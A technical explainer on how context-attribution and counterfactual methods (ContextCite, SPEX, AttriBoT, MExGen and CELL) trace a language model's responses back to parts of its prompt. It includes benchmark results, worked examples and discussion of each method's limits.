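In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-70B was asked which artist has worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It correctly named Steven Wilson and his album *Grace for Drowning*. ContextCite gave the highest score, 7.96, to the sentence with the album's release date. The sentence listing King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators scored 5.17, and the one describing the album as his second solo record scored 4.88. A reader can check the answer against those three sentences.

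Phrases that follow from earlier phrases are harder to explain. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the user selects the second sentence, ContextCite may find no source for it, because the model can derive the age from its own first sentence, which stays in place during every ablation. The remedy is to explain the first sentence as well. *Tokengeist* (2026) automates this backward tracing for conversations with AI agents, where a statement may depend on an earlier turn that depends on another. Its recursive search worked with ContextCite's scores as well as with attention-based ones, but each use of ContextCite took 64 runs over the conversation.

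### How ContextCite performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers questions from entire Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. In HotpotQA, it must combine facts from several short documents and ignore irrelevant ones, and the documents for each question total 42 sentences on average. In CNN DailyMail, it summarises news articles, which average 32 sentences. The team scored each sentence of a response separately and averaged the results.

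The ContextCite paper compares its method with four others. Two of them, leave-one-out and gradient norm, are described earlier. The attention method adds up the attention weights from the response to each sentence's tokens, averaged over every attention head in every layer. Semantic similarity uses a separate model to compare the meaning of each source sentence with that of the statement, so it doesn't account for how the language model behaves.

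With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four methods on the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. Its results improved further with up to 256 ablations. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so good results on one model are weak evidence that it will work on another. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

When $k$ is 1, ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out, because the log-probability drop is exactly what leave-one-out measures. On CNN DailyMail, ContextCite's 32 ablations take about as much compute as deleting every sentence once. ContextCite uses less compute on long contexts like those in TyDi QA, where it needs about a fifth as many runs as leave-one-out.

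Trinh and colleagues later ran ContextCite and published exact linear datamodeling scores. For Llama-3-8B, they were 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on CNN DailyMail and 0.87 on HotpotQA. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, they were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.77. These scores are high, but the test especially favors ContextCite, which fits its attribution scores to random ablations like those in the test.

HotpotQA had the lowest score for all three models that Trinh and colleagues tested. This is consistent with the linear model working poorly when an answer depends on a combination of facts, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

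### When the answer needs two sentences

In the earlier example, the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" depends on two sentences. Suppose its log odds are 2 if both are present and −2 otherwise. These invented figures correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The table compares this case with one where the sentences repeat the same fact, so either is enough, and one where each sentence adds something of its own.

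| Sentences present | Both needed | Either enough | Separate effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the first | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the second | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Linear score of each** | **2** | **2** | **2** |
| **Leave-one-out score of each** | **4** | **0** | **2** |

If all four subsets count equally and the small LASSO penalty is ignored, the linear fit gives each sentence a score of 2 in all three cases. An irrelevant sentence would score zero, well below that, so the fit does identify both sentences as part of the inference. But a reader can't tell from the scores whether removing one sentence would destroy the answer, weaken it or make no difference.

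The linear model's predictions are also inaccurate. In the first case, it predicts log odds of −1 with one of the argument's two sentences and 1 with both. These correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%, but the true probabilities are 12% and 88%.

Leave-one-out does distinguish the three cases. If a sentence has a high ContextCite score and a leave-one-out score near zero, the context probably contains the same information somewhere else. If the leave-one-out score is much higher than the ContextCite score, the sentence probably matters only in combination with others. Checking the few highest-scoring sentences this way takes one extra run per sentence.

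Longer chains make the problem worse. If an answer needs three facts, a sentence makes a difference only when the other two are present, which happens in a quarter of the subsets, so its score is a quarter of the full gap. With five facts, the share falls to a sixteenth, and all five sentences appear together in only one of 32 ablations on average. ContextCite could easily finish its runs without testing a subset that makes the response likely.

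The same arithmetic applies to repeated facts. If five sentences state a fact, each gets a sixteenth of the gap, and on average 31 of 32 ablations contain at least one copy. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts from long documents and found copies of 59 elsewhere in the same document, nearly always on another page.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few ablations from the fit and checking how well the scores predict them. This is sensible, but a good result doesn't rule out an interaction. In the "both needed" case, the linear datamodeling score over the four subsets is 0.82, because the linear model still ranks the full context first.

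### Finding interactions

The obvious solution, scoring combinations of sentences as well as single ones, is difficult because there are so many combinations. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, more than 150,000 triples and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets in total.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, exploit the fact that very few combinations usually matter. They write the model's output $f(S)$, when only the units in $S$ are present, as a sum over all possible combinations $T$:

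$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on/off switches. The sign of each term depends on whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of the units in $T$, and $F(T)$ measures the importance of the combination $T$. In the table above, the coefficient for the pair is 1 if both sentences are needed, −1 if either is enough and 0 if their effects are separate. The coefficients for the individual sentences are the same in all three cases, so only the pair's coefficient distinguishes them, and a linear fit leaves it out.

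SPEX finds the large coefficients without computing all of them. It chooses ablations so that each measurement mixes a known batch of coefficients. When only one coefficient in a batch is large, a further series of ablations flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the combination of units it belongs to. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which recover a message sent over a noisy line. SPEX can handle contexts of about 1,000 units, while earlier methods for measuring interactions were limited to around 20.

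Kang and colleagues judged the methods by how well they predicted the model's output for random ablations. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. For one HotpotQA question with a context of 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-way combination was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat set of words and don't show how the words combine. A match therefore supports SPEX's choice of sentences but not the kind of interaction it reports.

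Kang and colleagues give another example of what interactions can add to an explanation. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

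This method needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a combination of three units matters, smaller combinations of the same units usually matter too. In their tests, more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one unit from an important combination were also important. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they can split on one unit and then on a second within the same branch. ProxySPEX runs the model on random ablations, trains a set of trees to predict the results and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

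On four datasets, including HotpotQA, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. As the number of ablations grew, LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising. SPEX beat LASSO only with many ablations, so a more expressive method can give worse explanations when it has too little data.

ProxySPEX still needs many more model runs than ContextCite. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ ablations for $n$ units, or 768 to 7,168 runs for HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences. The lowest figure is 24 times ContextCite's 32. A reader who only wants to find the source of a sentence will rarely need ProxySPEX. It is more useful for working out why a model keeps failing on one kind of question, though Kang and colleagues warn that reading through a list of interactions by hand can be slow.

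### Cutting the cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that an explanation with 32 ablations takes 32 times as much computing time as generating the response. The real ratio can be lower, because a model writes a response one token at a time but can score an existing response in a single pass. That is still too much for a service that explains every answer.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returned to leave-one-out and made it much faster with three shortcuts. First, it reuses the model's intermediate results for the unchanged text before the deleted sentence, which made the procedure about 1.6 times faster in practice. Second, it deletes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. Third, it uses a small model from the same family to score the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation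 of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they defined accuracy as agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to estimate.

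Trinh and colleagues' results were more mixed. On TyDi QA, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked unit lowered the log probability of Qwen3-8B's responses by 100 on average, compared with 62 for ContextCite. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's top-ranked unit caused the larger drop, 64 compared with 39 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out always ranks first the unit whose removal lowers the log probability most, so the second result suggests that AttriBoT's approximations sometimes miss that unit.

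ContextCite draws all of its ablations in advance. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) instead use the results so far to choose the next subset. They needed up to 30% fewer runs for explanations of equal or better quality. Like ContextCite, their method relies on a linear model, so it doesn't solve the problem of interactions.

None of these methods comes with a guarantee that its scores are close to the true values. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved one for leave-one-out. Their algorithm fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them and measures how the output responds to small changes in many tokens at once. To estimate every leave-one-out effect with an error of about $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of model evaluations proportional to

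$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The length of the context does not appear in this formula. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, which roughly means that complicated interactions among many tokens have little effect on the output near the full prompt. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but that is a very small model. The algorithm also needs gradients, so it can't explain a model that is available only through an API. Even a perfect estimate would share leave-one-out's problem with repeated facts, which can get low scores because removing one copy leaves the others in the prompt.

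## Explaining a summary at several levels of detail with MExGen

MExGen, the attribution method in ICX360, can score a text at several levels of detail. It scores sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. ContextCite scores every unit at a single level, usually the sentence. MExGen can also explain a model that returns only text, while ContextCite needs the model's token probabilities. Because MExGen removes only a few units at a time, it can miss a fact that the text states several times.

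The Telford news report from the ICX360 demonstration shows how the method works. DistilBART, a small summarisation model, wrote its one-sentence summary.

### Scoring the sentences

MExGen first divides the text with spaCy. In the Telford report, spaCy finds the eight sentences but puts the fifth sentence's closing quotation mark at the start of the sixth. Users can exclude parts of the prompt from scoring. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues excluded punctuation, system prompts and, for question answering, the question.

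MExGen then needs a scalarizer. When token probabilities are available, it uses the average log probability of the original summary's tokens:

$$S(x; y^o) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y^o$ is the original summary, $\ell$ is its length in tokens and $x$ is a version of the article with some units missing. Averaging keeps the scores for long and short summaries on a similar scale.

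The next step is to choose which versions to test. C-LIME, one of MExGen's two main attribution algorithms, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME:

$$\xi = \arg\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z^{(i)})\Big(w^{\top}z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)}; y^o)\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

As in LIME, $z^{(i)}$ records which units version $i$ keeps, and the fitted weights $\xi$ are the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the penalty $R$ to zero in their experiments, so every unit gets a score.

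C-LIME differs from LIME in how many perturbed versions of the text it tests and how much text it removes from each. LIME tests thousands by default, however short the text is, while C-LIME sets a limit per unit, typically 5 or 10. LIME may drop any number of units at once, even all of them, while C-LIME drops at most $K$, where $K$ is 2 or 3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite earlier research in which staying close to the original input made explanations more faithful. They also tried filling the gaps with words from a BERT language model, but found no measurable benefit over deleting the text.

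According to IBM's *API reference*, ICX360 defaults to 10 perturbations per unit and removes at most two units at once. With eight sentences, this cap allows only 37 versions of the article: the intact one, eight with one sentence missing and 28 with two missing. The paper's weighting scheme gives each of these three groups the same total weight, so the intact article counts as much as all 28 versions with two missing combined.

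IBM's *MExGen Quick Start* gives these scores for the Telford report:

| Sentence | C-LIME score |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Workers found a skull beside the M54 slip road | 0.515 |
| 2. It belonged to an adult male | 0.008 |
| 3. Police found "further skeletal remains" | 0.629 |
| 4. The slip road is partly closed | 0.022 |
| 5. The investigation is at an early stage | 0.030 |
| 6. Police are asking about missing people | 0.008 |
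| 7. Archaeologists may help | −0.005 |
| 8. Police will give updates | 0.009 |

Deleting the third sentence lowers the average log probability by about 0.63, which makes a typical token of the summary a little over half as likely. Over 25 tokens, this drop would compound to make the whole summary about seven million times less likely. MExGen's scores look much smaller than ContextCite's because they are averages per token, while ContextCite's are for the whole response.

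IBM interprets the top score as a sign that the model closely paraphrased the third sentence. It interprets the second-highest score, which belongs to the first sentence, as a sign that the model turned "M54 slip road" into "motorway". The second interpretation is plausible, but the sentence scores can't confirm it. The first sentence also mentions the human skull and Telford, and its score measures the effect of the whole sentence on the entire summary. Finding out which part mattered requires scoring smaller units.

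### Facts that the cap hides

Suppose three sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to include that fact in its summary. With a cap of 2, at least one of the three remains in every version of the article, so the output never changes and all three score zero, just like irrelevant sentences. Running more perturbations doesn't help, because none can remove all three.

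If each sentence had a 50% chance of staying, as in ContextCite, an average of one version in eight would lack all three, or four of ContextCite's usual 32 ablations. If losing the fact lowers the log probability by 5, a linear fit to these samples would give each copy a score of about 1.25.

In the Telford report, for example, the first three sentences all mention the skull, so with ICX360's default settings, every version of the report mentions it at least once. The scores therefore can't show how much the summary depends on the report mentioning a skull at all.

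Two copies are less of a problem because C-LIME can remove both, but their scores are still low. Suppose two sentences in an eight-sentence article state the same fact, and losing both again lowers the log probability by 5. A weighted fit to all 37 versions gives each copy a score of about 0.48, while each has a Shapley value of 2.5. If only one sentence stated the fact, it would score 5. In a 30-sentence article, each copy would score only about 0.12 if C-LIME tested removing both. It might not test that pair, because there are 435 possible pairs and the default budget allows 300 perturbations.

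MExGen's other main algorithm, L-SHAP, estimates Shapley values by looking only at each unit's neighbours. Let $N_s$ be the units within $M$ places of unit $s$, and let $x^{(A)}$ be the text without the units in $A$. The score is

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\ |A| \le K}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\Big[S(x^{(A)}; y^o) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})}; y^o)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the drop caused by removing unit $s$ when the units in $A$ are already missing. L-SHAP averages this drop over all sets $A$ of the same size and then over the sizes from 0 to $K$.

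The cap in this formula doesn't count unit $s$, so L-SHAP can remove up to $K+1$ units. With $M$ and $K$ both set to 2, it can detect a fact stated in three consecutive sentences, although each sentence scores only 0.28 when the gap is 5. If the copies are far apart, they still score zero. L-SHAP therefore misses a pattern common in news reports, which often state the main point at the top and return to it near the end.

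### Explaining a model that returns only text

When a service hides its token probabilities, a user can't find out how likely the model is to write the original summary from a shortened article. Seeing probabilities for only the few most likely tokens doesn't solve the problem, because after a deletion the words of the original summary may be too unlikely to appear among them.

Some servers offer a way round this. For Granite-3.3-8B, an IBM model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues had the server return the log probabilities of the tokens in its input while generating no new text. Where this isn't possible, MExGen lets the model write a new summary for each shortened article and measures how similar it is to the original. ICX360 offers several measures:

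- **Embedding similarity** turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
- **BERTScore** does this for individual tokens, representing each one in its context. It matches the tokens of one summary with similar tokens in the other and measures how well they match overall.
- **BARTScore** gives the new summary to a second language model and computes the average log probability that this model assigns to the original summary.
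- **The entailment score** comes from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. MExGen can check both directions, from the original to the new summary and back, and combine the two probabilities into log odds.

ICX360 also has a close relative of BARTScore called SUMM, which imitates the SHAP library's method for text-only models.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of summaries. If a new summary said that police had found *no* further remains, its wording would be nearly identical to the original's, so embedding similarity and BERTScore would probably stay high, but an entailment model should detect the contradiction.

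All of these similarity measures also measure something slightly different from the log probability. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the original summary from 60% to 40% but the model still writes the same summary, the log probability falls while every similarity measure stays at its maximum. Similarity can also fall when the probability barely changes, because a small change can be enough to make the model choose a different first word and so write a different sentence. Text-only explanations also take longer, since the model must write a new summary for each version of the input instead of scoring an existing one.

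IBM's *MExGen for Summarization* applies five of these measures to an article about Inditex, the company that owns the clothing chain Zara. DistilBART's summary states that half-year profits rose sharply, helped by a surge in sales. BERTScore, BARTScore and SUMM rank the sentence about net earnings first. Embedding similarity favours a sentence about new online stores, and the entailment score favours an analyst's prediction that Inditex may not need to open as many shops. The summary doesn't mention shops, and the other four measures give the analyst's sentence only about a third of their top score.

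Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings across 1,000 news articles. BERTScore and embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.91. BARTScore and SUMM had a correlation of 0.95, which isn't surprising because they used the same underlying model. The correlation between log probability and the text-only measures was much lower, from 0.43 for BARTScore to 0.58 for both BERTScore and embedding similarity.

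The researchers therefore recommend log probability when it is available. Of the alternatives, they found that BERTScore came closest to it on the news summaries. With a correlation of 0.58, the two could easily rank different sentences first, so it makes sense to run two dissimilar measures and be wary of sentences that only one ranks highly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could choose perturbations that hide a model's undesirable behaviour. Text-only access helps with auditing because an outside party that can send its own prompts to the model doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of perturbations.

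### From sentences to phrases

Once every sentence has a score, MExGen picks the ones worth splitting. It first rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1:

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1$$

It then splits sentences that are among the top $k$ and have a rescaled score of at least $\phi$. For DistilBART's summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set $k$ to 3 and $\phi$ to 1/3. In the Telford report, MExGen therefore splits the third sentence, which has a score of 1, and the first, which has 0.64. The fifth sentence has the next highest score, −0.89, and stays whole.

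To split a sentence into phrases, MExGen starts at the main verb and looks at each group of words that depends on it. A group of up to 10 words becomes a phrase, and MExGen divides longer groups in the same way. It then merges some stray single words with their neighbours. The opening sentence of the Inditex article splits into five phrases, including "The world's biggest clothing retailer" and "in the six months to 31 July".

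MExGen then scores the new phrases together with the sentences it left whole. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for the Telford report, with BERTScore as the scalarizer, the most important phrases included "further skeletal remains" and the mention of the M54. This is better evidence that the model got "motorway" from "M54" than the sentence scores were.

Splitting only a few sentences saves a lot of computation. In the Inditex example, L-SHAP needed 132 versions of the article to score 17 sentences. Splitting the top two sentences gave 31 units in total, and scoring those took another 258 versions. L-SHAP needs about nine versions per unit, so if every sentence had split into eight phrases, scoring all the phrases at once would have taken about 1,200 versions instead of 390.

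The phrase scores also correct a misleading sentence score. One of the two top-scoring sentences was about new online stores, but spaCy had joined it to a headline about Zara's founder. When the sentence was split into phrases, "How Zara's founder became" had one of the highest scores on every measure, while "had expanded its online stores" scored close to zero on most. The sentence seems to have mattered mainly because it named Zara, which the summary also names.

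However, the summary ended with "helped by a surge in sales" when L-SHAP scored the sentences, but the model left those words out when L-SHAP scored the phrases, so the two sets of scores explain slightly different outputs. The cause may be differences in spacing when the toolkit puts the article back together. ICX360 returns the summary with each set of scores, so users can check whether it changed.

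Smaller units don't always make an explanation more faithful. IBM found that mixed sentence and phrase scores were generally more faithful than sentence scores for DistilBART on this article. For a two-billion-parameter Granite model, sentence scores were about as faithful as the mixed scores, and sometimes more faithful.

The last step is to colour the text. ICX360 divides each score by the largest one and takes the square root of the result, ignoring the sign. In the Telford report, the fifth sentence has about 5% of the top score but gets 22% of the full colour strength. The square root makes weak influences easier to see, but also makes them look stronger than they are. Some unit always gets the full colour, even in an article where no sentence matters much. To compare articles by eye, users need to set the same scaling factor for all of them.

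### Comparison with SHAP and Captum

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen with perturbation curves. They used two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were DistilBART, Flan-T5-Large, Llama-3-8B and Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. For the news articles, they used 1,000 examples per dataset with DistilBART and 500 with Flan-UL2 and Llama-3. For SQuAD, they used 1,000 questions.

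The table gives the area under each curve up to 20% of tokens removed. Higher is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable. The rows for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large use log probability, and the others use SUMM.

| Dataset | Model | SHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSum | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
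| XSum | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen's algorithms beat SHAP's partition method in seven of the eight rows, although SHAP could run the model at least as many times. The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where MExGen was still ahead for the first 5% of tokens removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have caught up because it tests the removal of larger groups of units than MExGen's cap allows.

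The comparison may be slightly unfair to SHAP. The researchers added up SHAP's scores for all the response tokens to get one score per unit, and they treat the total as an explanation of the summed log probability. But SHAP normally uses log odds, which can distort such totals.

Captum's version of LIME could run only on DistilBART with XSum, because it needs token probabilities and doesn't support Flan-T5-Large. C-LIME was clearly better, even though Captum's LIME used the same units and at least as many model runs, so the advantage probably comes from how C-LIME chooses and weights perturbations.

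Plain leave-one-out, with MExGen's units and refinement, also did nearly as well as C-LIME and L-SHAP. For DistilBART on XSum, it scored 13.1, compared with 13.6 for C-LIME and 9.4 for SHAP. Most of the improvement over SHAP therefore doesn't depend on the regression or the Shapley estimate. It may come from using whole sentences and phrases as units. Leave-one-out needs only one run per unit, so it is a sensible first choice when the number of runs must be kept low.

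The similar results for larger models have another explanation too. To save computation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored the sentences for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3 with leave-one-out, whichever algorithm they were testing, and used C-LIME and L-SHAP only for the phrases or words. If two sentences stated the same fact, both could score near zero in the first round, and MExGen would then never split them.

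### Comparison with the model's own explanation

Asking the model which sentences it used would take much less computation, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested that as well. They gave the model its summary and the article, with each unit numbered, and asked it to list the most important units in order. The list covered 30% of the units. They tested Granite-3.3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

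| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | Granite-3.3-8B | Log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSum | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSum | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
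| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME did better than the model's own ranking every time. With log probability, its area was about twice as large or more. The test favors MExGen, though, because each row uses the same scalarizer to produce MExGen's scores and to evaluate them, while the models weren't told the measure when they made their rankings.

DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, where its own ranking matched leave-one-out. It is now an old model, and these results don't show whether a current one would still do worse than C-LIME. The task was also easier than MExGen's, since the models had to provide only a ranking, not numerical scores.

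### What users thought of the explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed employees at a large technology company. They recruited 96 who described themselves as machine-learning practitioners and used language models, and kept the responses of 88. Each participant saw articles from a set of ten XSum examples, with DistilBART's summaries and coloured explanations. For each pair of explanations, participants chose the one they thought better explained how the model had generated the summary.

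Participants considered BERTScore more faithful than log probability by 57% to 35%, and the rest found the two identical. They also preferred BERTScore, by 64% to 31%. The automated test had instead favored log probability, since explanations that used it performed well whichever measure the researchers used to judge them.

Participants also rated C-LIME significantly higher than L-SHAP, although the two had done about equally well in the automated test. They showed no significant preference between C-LIME and SHAP, despite a large difference in the automated test. About 56% preferred a mix of sentences and phrases, the multi-level feature MExGen is named for, to sentences alone, but this majority was not statistically significant.

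Participants could only judge whether the coloured passages looked like a reasonable source for the summary, because they couldn't delete a sentence and see what the model did. An explanation can pass that test by highlighting what a person would have used, even if the model relied on something else. Researchers call looking reasonable in this way plausibility, as distinct from faithfulness to what the model used. BERTScore may have an advantage here because it measures changes in the summary's text, which a reader would notice. Log probability also responds to changes that never appear in the text.

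Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perceptions, but they take it to imply that text-only access may sometimes be no worse than access to probabilities. That doesn't follow from what people found convincing. Their automated results are better evidence for the claim. On DistilBART's XSum summaries, C-LIME with BERTScore could beat SHAP even when log probability was the measure.

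Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Urban (2026), in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, tried this with an eight-billion-parameter language model in place of a person. The judge had to pick DistilBART's summary of an XSum article from five candidates. Its prompt included examples of DistilBART's summaries, with or without C-LIME scores from ICX360. On 100 articles, it was right 6.4% of the time without the scores and at most 8.6% with them, a difference within the normal variation between runs. On another 200 articles, phrase scores lowered its accuracy from 6.2% to between 4.2% and 4.5%.

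All of these figures are far below the 20% that random guessing would achieve. The judge chose Llama-3's more fluent summary more than 80% of the time, so the results reflect the judge's behavior as much as MExGen's. Urban also found little in the scores that could have helped the judge identify DistilBART's summary. The candidate summaries often drew on the same opening sentences of the article, so knowing that those sentences mattered to DistilBART did not distinguish its summary from the others. The important phrases could even point to the wrong candidate, because Llama-3 tended to copy them almost word for word while DistilBART rephrased them.

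## Explaining a response by editing the prompt with CELL

CELL, the contrastive method in ICX360, explains a response with an edited prompt instead of a set of scores. The edited prompt shows how a slight change to the original would have led the model to respond differently. Such contrastive, or counterfactual, explanations are common for automated decisions. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they had asked for $16,000 less.

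A loan decision has two outcomes, so anyone can see when it has changed. A language model's wording can change after almost any edit, and most of those changes don't matter. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore let the user choose a score that measures the relevant kind of difference. They state the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x}\ f(x_0, x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\big(x_0,\ \mathrm{LLM}(x_0),\ \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

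Here $x_0$ is the original prompt and $x$ is an edited one. The function $f$ counts how many pieces of the prompt the edit replaces, $g$ is the user's score, and $\delta$ is the threshold the score has to reach. CELL needs only the text of the model's responses.

### Deciding what counts as different

Luss and colleagues use three scores:

- **Preference** comes from SteamSHP, a model trained to predict which of two responses people would find more helpful. It gives each response a probability of being the better reply to the original prompt, and the score is the difference between the two.
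- **Contradiction** comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, like the one behind MExGen's entailment score, which can also label two texts as contradictory or neutral. The score is the probability that the new response contradicts the old one, minus the probability that the old response contradicts itself. The second number should be close to zero and serves as a reference point.
- **BLEU** needs no extra model. It measures how many word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 1. If $a$ is the overlap between the two prompts and $b$ the overlap between the two responses, the score is $0.2a + 0.8(1 - b)$.

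With the BLEU score, an edit that leaves the response unchanged gets at most 0.2. An edit gets 0.88 if the new prompt overlaps 80% with the original prompt and the new response overlaps only 10% with the original response. Because BLEU compares wording rather than meaning, a response that says the same thing in new words counts as very different.

### Two ways to search

Both of CELL's search methods split the prompt into pieces of one or more consecutive words, mask a piece, and have the infiller replace it with text that can be longer or shorter than the original. Some evidence suggests that fluent replacements improve explanations. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used a language model to fill the gaps in LIME's perturbed texts and beat standard LIME by 34% to 135% on a common accuracy measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, however, found no benefit from infilling in MExGen. The infiller also limits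 which explanations CELL can find, because the search only considers edits that the infiller writes.

The simpler search, m-CELL, replaces each piece of the prompt in turn and runs the model on every edited prompt. If the best score reaches the threshold, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps the best edit and tries replacing each remaining piece. A prompt with $n$ pieces takes $n$ calls in the first round and at most $n(n+1)/2$ in total. The maximum is 28 calls for seven pieces, but 20,100 for a 400-word article split into pairs of words.

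In later rounds, the paper's pseudocode compares each new response with the response to the current edited prompt, not the response to the original prompt. After several rounds, m-CELL could therefore find an edit that passes the threshold even though its response differs little from the original one. Users would need to compare those two responses themselves to rule this out.

The full CELL search has a fixed budget of model calls, $B$, which it divides between new edits and promising old ones. It starts with a few random edits, makes further edits to each, keeps the best results and explores those more thoroughly. With a budget of 50, the paper's formulas work out as follows:

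1. The quota for one round is $\lfloor B/\ln B \rfloor = 12$ calls, and the search begins with four edits of the original prompt.
2. It makes one further edit to each and runs the model on the results, which takes four calls.
3. It keeps the best two and makes three further edits to each, which takes six more calls.

If nothing has reached the threshold after these ten calls, the next round starts with eight edits. By default, up to half build on prompts from earlier rounds, and the rest start from the original prompt.

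The pseudocode never scores the starting edits, so every prompt CELL tests has at least two replaced pieces. It also has no step that removes unnecessary replacements. CELL therefore does not always return the smallest edit that works, even though that is the stated goal.

### The best price to Los Angeles

IBM's *CELL Quick Start* applies both searches to the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" Flan-T5-Large, a small model from Google, answers "Airline". When CELL replaces "way" with "price", the answer becomes "$1,099". This takes ten calls, as calculated above. CELL also lists a second replacement, of "to Los" with "to Los", where the infiller returned the original words. The simpler search finds the same edit in seven calls, one for each pair of words in the question and one for the last word.

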